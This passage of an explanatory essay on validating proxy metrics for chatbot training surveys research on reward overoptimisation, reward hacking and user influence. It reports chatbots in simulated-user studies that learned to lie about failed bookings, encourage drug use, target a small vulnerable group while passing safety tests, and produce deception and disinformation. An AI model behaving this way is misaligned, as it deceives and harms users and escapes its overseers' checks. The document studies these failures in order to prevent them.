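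Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original one, and $R$ the average rise in the gold score. Two formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises early on, and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. This $\beta$ is not the weight on the KL penalty. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where $R = \alpha^2/4\beta$. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

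With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-N, the peak is at $d = 2$. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to drafting about 147 replies.

| Replies drafted, N | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Noise alone can't produce this decline, because the target keeps rising when the errors are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to prefer longer answers without limit. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails, suspect that the errors depend on the benefit, so whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make a reply worse.

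The formulas predict fairly well. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N form using data up to 1,000 replies and confirmed it with as many as 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. In the invented example, halving $\beta$ would double the height of the peak and move it from 147 replies to about 24 million, so a better reward model can make the downturn irrelevant in practice. Training on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models hardly beat chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence.

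Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N did, both to reach its peak and to pass it, so a limit of three nats allows a different amount of optimisation pressure under each method.

The gold score also comes from a model and can be wrong, as the experiment's riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" shows. Among ten replies, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a reply about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a reply about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the right answer's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's, and the divergence from people's wellbeing could begin earlier.

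These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, so their constants are out of date. The shape of the curve has held up in at least one other setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted their results. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. The judge was again a model, GPT-4. A company today would have to fit its own curve, using something better than a model as the judge.

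### What validation missed in Meta's experiment

More recent work at Meta used heart reactions from real users. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were common enough to train on, easy to interpret and more strongly linked to retention than thumbs-up ratings were. Their reward model had already predicted hearts well for ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

The experiment also shows how well the reward model predicted hearts once a chatbot had been trained on it. The table compares the rise in the reward model's average score with the rise in real hearts, and gives the share of replies that broke safety rules on prompts written to provoke violations.

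| Weight on hearts | Predicted rise in hearts | Actual rise (95% interval) | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 9.7% (0.7% to 18.7%) | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 28% (18.7% to 37.4%) | 12.7% |

Both forecasts were too high, as we would expect after selecting on a noisy score, but both fall within the intervals. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every prompt as independent even though many came from the same users. The reward model therefore still predicted hearts fairly well under optimisation. The problems were the lower helpfulness scores and the needless goodbyes.

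Meta could not have learned this from the ten earlier versions, because it had not pushed any of them towards whatever earned hearts most easily. Their record justified using the reward model to compare chatbots like them, but not to train one.

The optimisation pressure was not extreme. At each step the team picked the best of only four replies, and a KL penalty discouraged drift from the original chatbot, though training ran for around 10,000 steps. Han and colleagues report no visible gaming of the reward at the lower weight, but goodbyes nearly tripled even at that weight. They suggest counting hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. That would probably reduce needless farewells, but it depends on the helpfulness model, which is another proxy.

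The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warmer reply could easily help someone or keep them from seeking help elsewhere. Han and colleagues measured no wellbeing outcome, so we can't tell from their results which of the three weights was best for users.

### Staying close to the original chatbot

A KL penalty assumes that the reward model is accurate near the original chatbot and that no nearby reply has an absurdly high score. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping in their experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the chatbot had moved from the original, and the penalty only made it stop sooner. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

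Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty. They define a good proxy as one that correlates with the target under a base policy, the system's behaviour before optimisation. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the target lower than it was under the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. A system that maximises average speed uses self-driving cars to block the motorway ramps, so traffic already on the motorway goes faster while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

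Let $r$ be the correlation under the base policy, $g$ the gain in the target and $\tilde g$ the gain in the proxy, both in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$g \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the system has moved from the base policy. It grows much faster than KL divergence when something rare becomes common. In the faulty reward model example, $\chi^2$ is about 1, compared with a KL divergence of 0.006. The theorem's recommended penalty is roughly 10 points, which cancels the gain from exploiting the fault.

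We can use the inequality to find how many replies the advice chatbot may safely draft. For best-of-N sampling, $\chi^2 = N^2/(2N-1) - 1$. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5, the right-hand side is positive only up to $N = 5$. With a correlation of 0.9, it stays positive into the mid-fifties. In the first table, which assumes that benefit and score are jointly normal, drafting 1,000 replies still helped users at a correlation of 0.5. The inequality gives a much lower limit because it does not make that assumption, and a correlation measured on ordinary replies is no evidence that the assumption holds at the extremes.

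Laidlaw and colleagues measure divergence differently when a system takes many actions in a row, comparing the situations it ends up in as well as the actions it takes in each. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A controller that gives slightly less insulin each time looks very similar to the base policy action by action, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The table shows the patient's health scores, where nearer to zero is better.

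| Training | True score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true score | −43.4 |

The two ways of measuring divergence are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one question, but they differ when training covers a whole conversation. An adviser who is slightly more soothing in each of fifty chats could have a large cumulative effect on a user. In the single-reply chatbot test, the new penalty had a small advantage over the KL penalty. The true score, again given by a larger reward model, rose from 16.37 to 16.81 with the KL penalty and to 16.94 with the new one, but fell to 9.16 without any penalty.

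Those results use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding it required the true score. The theorem also needs $r$, which nobody can calculate without measuring the target on at least a sample. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, sought a rule for when developers should stop optimising a proxy. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids and decision trees, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. They paired true rewards with proxies of varying similarity and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward first rose and then fell.

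They explain this by treating every possible pattern of behaviour as a point in a solid with flat faces, and a reward function as a direction in which to climb. Inside the solid, the system can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the target if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the system reaches a face, it has to slide along it, and this new direction may lower the target. The chatbot followed the same kind of path when it used up spare resources before taking any from a user's finances.

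If the developer knows that the angle between proxy and target is at most $\theta$, the rule is to stop training once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times its greatest possible rate. The earlier user began with 3 units of calm and 3 of financial health. The proxy was calm and the target was calm plus finances, so the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is about 0.71. At first, each unit of movement adds a full unit of calm. Spare resources run out when calm reaches 3.58, and each further unit of movement would add only 0.55. That is below the threshold, so training stops there, with a total of 6.58 out of a possible 6.64.

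A company that wrongly believed the angle to be 10 degrees would use a threshold of 0.17 and carry on until the user's total had dropped to 5.67, below the 6 she started with. Karwowski and colleagues make the general point that if the true angle is larger than the developer thinks, early stopping may be no better than not stopping at all.

With a correct bound on the angle, the rule prevented the target reward from falling in every experiment by Karwowski and colleagues. But it is pessimistic, because it stops as soon as any target within the permitted angle could suffer. This caution reduced reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential, and suggest estimating the angle with an expensive measurement of the target, such as expert judgement. Nobody can compute the rule exactly for a large language model,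 so a chatbot developer would have to approximate it as well as estimate the angle.

Developers can also pause optimisation to collect fresh comparisons on the current chatbot and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a reinforcement-learning run into $k$ equal stages raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ don't change between stages. This delays the downturn but doesn't reduce ordinary noise. It also requires judges at the last stage to be as reliable as those at the first.

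### Ensembles and quantilizers

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, for example on different samples of the data. The developer uses their average score, or more cautiously their lowest, so that a reply must score well on all of them. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model's error has three times the variance of the benefit, as in the first example. If the errors are independent, averaging five models raises the correlation with benefit from 0.5 to 0.79. If two thirds of each model's error variance is shared by all five, the correlation rises only to 0.56. Five models trained on Meta's hearts would presumably all have scored goodbyes highly, because the preference for goodbyes came from the users.

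Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as an alternative to systems that maximise. A quantilizer takes the replies the original chatbot might give, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. No reply can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was. If the original chatbot urges one user in 100,000 to cut off their family, the quantilizer does so to at most one in 1,000, however highly the reward model scores that advice. The guarantee depends on how safe the original chatbot is, and it weakens as the developer narrows the selection. A harm that was already common may become far more common, and a rare catastrophe may still be unacceptable at 100 times its original rate.

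Best-of-N sampling has a similar limit, since it makes no reply more than N times as likely as it was under the original model. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, even when the average KL divergence from that model is small.

### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point in advance

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can decide how hard a proxy may be optimised. Training never achieves its objective exactly, and the objective never captures everything the developers intended. Without a mathematical description of those gaps, developers can't distinguish harmless ones from those that lead to collapse under strong optimisation pressure. The paper is about general-purpose AI systems. It warns that the collapse may be irreversible in these systems and concludes that there must be a limit on how far anyone optimises them.

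The claim is right for a developer who has only the proxy. The formula for the peak, the stopping rule and the lower bound on the target described above seem to contradict it, but each requires information about the target that this developer doesn't have. Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to gold scores, Karwowski and colleagues need a bound on the angle, and Laidlaw and colleagues need a correlation.

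For a developer with outside measures, the claim is too strong in one respect. Such a developer may not find the breaking point, but can find a level of pressure that is safely short of it. Suppose the advice company measures the real benefit of 500 randomly chosen replies and finds a correlation of 0.5 with their predicted ratings. The 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.43 to 0.56. At the bottom of the interval, Laidlaw and colleagues' inequality still guarantees a gain from drafting four replies, but not five. (The correlation has to be between the effects of replies. If well-off users both give more stars and do better in life, comparing users will exaggerate it.)

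Four replies is very little optimisation, and many companies would want to go further. They can, but beyond that point a correlation measured on ordinary replies can't rule out harm, so they need evidence from users of a chatbot optimised that hard.

### Setting the limit

The company should therefore test the proxy at several levels of optimisation. It could randomly assign users to the original chatbot or to versions that draft 4, 16 or 64 replies, and compare their debts and life satisfaction six months later. Suppose users of the 16-reply version owe less than users of the 4-reply version, but users of the 64-reply version owe more than both groups despite giving the most stars. The company has then validated the proxy only up to 16 replies. The best setting may be 30, but the company has no evidence for it.

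The limit should specify the optimisation method as well as the number, because a KL divergence that was safe for best-of-N sampling is only weak evidence that the same divergence is safe for reinforcement learning. It should also list the changes that would invalidate it, such as a weaker KL penalty, more training steps, a new reward model, or training on whole conversations after testing only single replies.

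People also optimise the proxy when they use it to choose which model to release. Han and colleagues recommend using their reward model, together with other checks, to block releases that would reduce hearts. If a team trains twenty versions and ships the one with the highest predicted hearts, it adds a round of best-of-20 selection to any optimisation done in training. A company that does this every month can leave the range in which the proxy was validated without changing any training settings.

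A proposal fails this check if its developers can't state the range of optimisation pressure over which an outside measure improved, or if they intend to optimise until the ratings level off. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall, so rising ratings are no reason to continue. To go beyond the tested range, the developers need new outside measurements at the higher pressure. Until they have them, they should ship the version they have tested.

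## Check whether the system changes the people who judge it

Limiting optimisation pressure is little use if the people who supply the ratings change along the way. Suppose a user starts using the advice chatbot believing that a good adviser tells people when they are wrong. After a year of gentle replies, she finds her sister's frankness unkind and gives five stars to advice she would once have called evasive. Her ratings are sincere and the reward model predicts them correctly, but they have risen because she has changed, and the advice is no better than before.

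Influence on the judge is a change that the system causes in the preferences, beliefs or rating habits of the people whose signals train it. It can happen without anyone planning it, because a system can score highly by giving better replies or by making users easier to please, and training reinforces both.

A chatbot can influence someone within a single reply, for example by flattering her or hiding a mistake just before she rates it. A company rewards slower influence only if it credits early replies for later reactions. It does this when it trains on whole conversations, or when it compares versions after people have used them for months and keeps the one with the best ratings.

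### Whose preferences count when preferences change

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning gives a person one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of functions $R_\theta$. Here $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, meaning any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect how they evaluate what the system does. The system's action $a_t$ can affect both the next state of the world $s_{t+1}$ and the person's next cognitive state $\theta_{t+1}$, with probabilities

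$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

In the simplest example, a system can show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories makes him believe them, and leaving him alone returns him to his original outlook. The table gives the value of each action to Bob in each state.

| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
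| Bob's preferences as a believer | −100 | 100 |

The next table adds up ten rounds, starting with Bob in his original state.

| Preferences that count | Always leave him alone | Always show theories |
|---|---|---|
| Those he had at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Those he has in each round | 100 | 800 |
| Those he has at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

If the system is judged by his original preferences, it should leave him alone. If each round is judged by the preferences he has at the time, it should convert him, because one bad round leads to nine good ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come close to the second objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases where the change is irreversible: if influencing someone raises the average reward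 above anything the system could achieve without it, the influence becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead.

A shorter planning horizon helps in Bob's case. Over two rounds, leaving him alone earns 20 and converting him earns 0, so converting him becomes the better choice only from the third round. But a system that plans one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A system with a longer horizon would avoid it. A short horizon also fails when people judge the outcome afterwards. If Bob rates a single round once it is over, converting him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this to ordinary training on human feedback, in which people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

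Counting only the original preferences can also cause problems. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would go on encouraging those patterns even if he later questioned them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a similar point, that personalised assistants gradually become misaligned with people and societies if they hold users to their past preferences. Original preferences can even favour changing someone in ways he later judges to be worse. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a system serves a man's greatest ambition, to be a poet, by pushing him into a life that he then dislikes and keeping him there.

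Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious requires a system to do at least as well as inaction, as judged by every version of the person. It rules out converting Bob, since his original self objects. It also rules out a personal-training app that nudges a tired woman called Diana off the sofa. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give her case the same numbers as Bob's, so any rule based only on those numbers must treat the two cases alike, though many people would welcome the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. To tell the cases apart, a reviewer needs to know how the change came about and what the person had asked for.

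### Language models trained on simulated users

The theory shows that an incentive exists, but a model might never learn to exploit it during training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs up or thumbs down. After each batch of conversations, the team trained the chatbot on the ratings and collected new ones.

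The four settings involved different kinds of influence:

- In therapy-style chats, users described an urge such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them. It learned to encourage them.
- In a booking task, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful rated the later conversation more highly if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more of them went ahead.
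- Users with political questions got stronger and stronger agreement, however extreme their views.

Only the third setting resembles Bob's, because there the chatbot gained by changing what people did and how they felt about it afterwards. In the booking task it gave them a false belief. In the therapy chats it didn't need to change anyone, because the simulated users already rewarded bad advice.

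The team then used background details to imply that most of the therapy users were independent and the rest were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else, so the average conversation would have looked fine. At that level, its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

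Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in conventional safety data, up to three quarters of the training set. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Second, they used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. Different versions of the filter used a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point harm score, and another used the rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, yet the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

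Williams and colleagues did not test real users, citing cost and ethics. They wrote the susceptible users' reactions into the simulation, so the results don't measure how many real people would reward such advice. The results do show that ordinary training can produce a chatbot that finds and exploits a weakness in a small group, if the weakness exists and the chatbot can recognise the group. The team found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models, which are now old, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

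A later experiment suggests that targeting depends on what the chatbot can tell about its users. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other readers had voted on who was at fault. When users had stated their goals during training, the chatbot learned to side with almost everyone who wanted validation, at fault or not, and became stricter with other people who were at fault. When the goals were hidden, it became more lenient with everyone. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised its endorsement of people at fault by three to four points. Asking the chatbot to be honest did not measurably reduce this effect.

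A company that gives its chatbot a memory of past conversations may therefore make it easier for the chatbot to target vulnerable users, so it should look at those groups separately. Without that memory, the same fault may spread across all users, so the company should check whether a minority's tastes have changed the advice everybody gets. Zhang and colleagues also trained with simulated users, and it isn't known whether real users would produce the same pattern.

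Optimising for an audience can encourage deception in other settings too. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. The models behaved this way even when instructed to stay truthful.

Companies already optimise chatbots on the behaviour of real users. *SAGE* (2026) describes eight rounds of changes to the instructions of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, each judged by whether people returned the next day. Next-day retention for the product as a whole rose by 13.7% over the period. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a three-week trial with about 6,700 users per group, in which a new version raised the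 share of people who came back within a week by 2.6 percentage points without increasing the time they spent chatting. Neither figure shows whether the chatbot helped people or only made them want to use it more.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models predicting thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable for directly optimising a production chatbot. Their predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had been earlier in the conversation, and they scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. The team still used them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

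### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot

The best evidence on how a chatbot changes real people comes from two trials at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up for five- to ten-minute conversations every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 British adults had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

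All participants talked to Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers computed a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that makes its replies more relationship-seeking when added. They added or subtracted it at different strengths to get five versions, from cold and formal (−1) to very warm (+1), with the unmodified model at 0. A relationship-seeking version might joke, claim to have feelings, confide in the user or show interest in continuing the relationship. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

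The trials separate liking from wanting. Liking is how pleasant or engaging an experience is, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while enjoying it less. For liking, participants rated the chatbot after every conversation. For wanting, they said each week how sad they were that their conversations had finished, which the researchers call separation distress, and at the end they said how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. (Attendance would have been a poor measure of wanting, because the researchers paid people to take part.)

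The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. The first five rows are in points on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome over four weeks | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (−1.9 to 2.3) |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
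| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 (3.2 to 8.5) |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

About half the fall from 11 points to 4 came from people finding the warm versions less engaging over time, and about half from their finding the cold ones more engaging. A company that collected ratings only in the first session would have greatly overestimated how much more engaging people would find a warm chatbot than a cold one a month later. Over that month, the warm versions made people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in AI companions. A single session had no clear effect on that interest a month later.

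Users of the warm versions gained no detectable psychosocial benefit. Their mood improved slightly more after each conversation, by 2.5 points on average, but this advantage shrank over the month. The interval for emotional health excludes a benefit as large as the 0.09 SD that people gained from four weeks without Facebook. These results compare versions of a chatbot, so they don't show whether talking to either version was better than not using the chatbot.

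Kirk and colleagues also measured how each participant's liking and wanting of the chatbot changed. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. 14% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23% came to want it more while liking it less. They treat this last pattern as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. When the warm version was combined with emotional topics, the estimate was one more for every 11.

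Separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can also be sad when something good ends, such as an evening class. At the close of the study, 44% chose to spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of this were twice as high as after a single session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials, so the difference may have other causes. The comparisons between versions are more reliable because people were randomly assigned within each trial.

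Using the warm versions also changed how people thought about AI. They placed their chatbot 14 points further towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and after four weeks they were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. People who have come to see a chatbot as a friend may well rate its replies by different standards.

The trials are limited as evidence about proxies because the researchers steered the models with a vector derived from synthetic examples, rather than training them on participants' ratings. The trials show that a chatbot's manner can change what people want, but not that training on ratings would produce that manner.

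Of the five versions Kirk and colleagues tested, people found the moderately warm one, with a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5, the most engaging. It also produced the most attachment and the greatest interest in AI companions. A company that picked the most engaging version would therefore have picked the one that most increased demand for itself. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a strength of about 0.28.

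### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

If someone has come to want what a system gives her, her satisfaction may not show that the system is good for her. Philosophers have long raised this doubt about satisfaction outside computing. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour to illustrate adaptive preference formation, in which people unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have. He distinguished this from deliberately shaping one's own character, as someone might by learning to enjoy a simpler life.

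The economist Amartya Sen criticised measures of welfare based on satisfaction because people adapt to deprivation. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of widowers but only about one in forty widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so Sen took their answers as a sign that they had learned to expect little. Martha Nussbaum drew on similar cases to argue that governments should secure a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and education, whether or not people complain about lacking them.

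A chatbot could produce the same effect by lowering what a person expects of her friends. If she has stopped hoping that they will call, she may report that she is content with the chatbot. But adaptation isn't always a mistake. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has adapted too, and few people would tell her that her pleasure doesn't count. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences can give people good reasons to act if they would endorse those preferences on reflection.

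L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences, such as having a first child, that teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. A new mother may be delighted with parenthood, but she is judging it by preferences that parenthood gave her. Neither her view before the birth nor her view afterwards is obviously the right one for judging whether she is better off. In 2019 Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this problem to nudges that people are meant to judge by their own standards. If a nudge changes those standards, people may approve of it afterwards whichever way it pushed them.

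### When a change is legitimate

Teachers and therapists change people's preferences as part of their work. A good music teacher leaves a pupil bored by pieces he used to love, and a therapist may help a man who avoids every party start wanting to go. If any change in preferences counted against a system, it would count against teachers and therapists too. Carroll and colleagues accept this, noting that influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. It matters which changes are legitimate, and writers have suggested several ways to tell.

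One test is awareness, meaning the person can see what is happening and why. A related test, from the philosopher John Christman, is whether she would have resisted the change if she had attended to how it came about. Bob might well have resisted if he had known that the system was showing him conspiracy theories to raise his ratings. But awareness is not enough, since many gamblers know how a slot machine works on them.

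Whether the person consented beforehand also matters. The man who avoids parties went to a therapist because he wanted to change. If Diana, on a good day, asked the training app to ignore her excuses on bad days, that request distinguishes her case from Bob's. Accepting an app's terms of service is much weaker evidence that someone consented to becoming attached to it. As Paul's examples suggest, people can't give fully informed consent to an experience if they can learn what it is like only by having it.

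People may also endorse a change afterwards. Bob the believer endorses his conversion too, so an endorsement counts for more if the person has had time away from the influence and understands how it worked. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines people whose moral judgements shift over time, argues that developers need to understand the mechanism behind a shift. A later judgement deserves more weight if it came from thinking through the relevant information.

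None of these marks is decisive alone, but together they separate most of the clear cases. The therapist's client asked for the change, can follow how it happens, and is usually still glad of it years after the last session. Bob did not ask for the change, may not know about it, and returns to his old view as soon as the system stops influencing him. Incentives also matter. A therapist paid by the hour and a chatbot trained to increase return visits are both rewarded when people keep coming back, but the therapist and client can agree on goals and on when to stop, while the chatbot's objective includes no stopping point.

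*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system influences people instead of judging each change. Developers would estimate how a person's preferences would have developed under a baseline system, then cap both the total departure from that path and the departure at any one step. This could catch rapid changes before people agree on whether those changes are legitimate. But the cap applies equally to good and bad changes, so it might rule out a tutor who gives a child a love of reading and allow an app that makes someone slightly less interested in her friends.

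### Running the check

The advice company should measure people's preferences before anyone uses the chatbot, for example by asking them to rate a fixed set of replies and to choose between descriptions of different lives, such as one with more support from a chatbot and one with more time among friends. It should then give a randomly chosen half of them access and ask the other half to wait six months. The waiting group will show how much people's preferences would have changed without the chatbot.

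After six months, both groups should answer the same questions again. If people with access now give higher ratings to the same fixed replies, while the waiting group does not, the chatbot has changed how they judge. The company should ask users separately how much they enjoy the chatbot and how much they want to keep using it. It can also offer them a small payment to give it up for a week, and the amount they turn down is further evidence of how much they want it. If they want it more while enjoying it less, and neither their debts nor their family relationships have improved, the company should treat rising retention as a warning.

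The company can then judge the same results by different preferences. Suppose people with access score 8 out of 10 for support from the chatbot and 4 for time with friends, while people in the waiting group score 3 for support from elsewhere online and 7 for time with friends. The table shows these scores weighted by what each group says matters to them.

| Preferences doing the judging | Weight on support / friends | With access | Waiting group | Gain |
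|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's before the trial | 0.3 / 0.7 | 5.2 | 5.8 | −0.6 |
| Waiting group's after six months | 0.4 / 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.4 | +0.2 |
| Users' after six months | 0.7 / 0.3 | 6.8 | 4.2 | +2.6 |

The chatbot is a great success if we judge it by the preferences users have now. It has done slight harm if we judge it by the preferences they started with, and the gain is negligible if we use the preferences they would probably have had without it. Nearly all of the apparent benefit comes from the change in what users value.

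Users' earlier preferences shouldn't automatically rule out counting a change as a gain. The man who avoided parties might have placed no value on friends before therapy, and by that standard his recovery would count as a loss. When the results conflict like this, the company should find out whether users asked for the change, understood how it was happening, and still endorse it after several weeks without the chatbot, though a break can itself alter what people want. If they sought the change and still value it, the company has a reasonable case for counting the gain.

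If they didn't, the proxy fails the check, and more ratings from the same users would only measure the change more precisely. Collecting ratings from newcomers instead would remove most of the slow influence, but not the faster kind, because a chatbot can flatter or mislead someone in a first conversation.

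## Test the proxy against later outcomes

Even if its users' tastes haven't changed, the advice company still doesn't know whether a version that earns more stars today will leave people owing less next year. It can wait and check their debts, or look for something it can measure sooner. Medical researchers have faced this choice for decades. A trial that counts deaths may take years and thousands of patients, so researchers often measure blood pressure or tumour size instead. They call an early measurement a surrogate when they use it to predict a treatment's effect on a later outcome.

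### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

Extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with an almost fourfold increase in cardiac deaths, according to Fleming and DeMets in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996). Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed these heartbeats, and American regulators approved them for people with severe arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether they prevented deaths.

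The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing arrhythmias with drugs reduced deaths. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept those whose arrhythmia a drug suppressed, about three quarters of the 2,309 recruited by March 1989. They then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, so the proxy had already improved in every patient they compared. After an average of ten months, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, as Journal Watch reported, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in the two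 groups, so watching only for these problems would not have warned doctors of the extra deaths.

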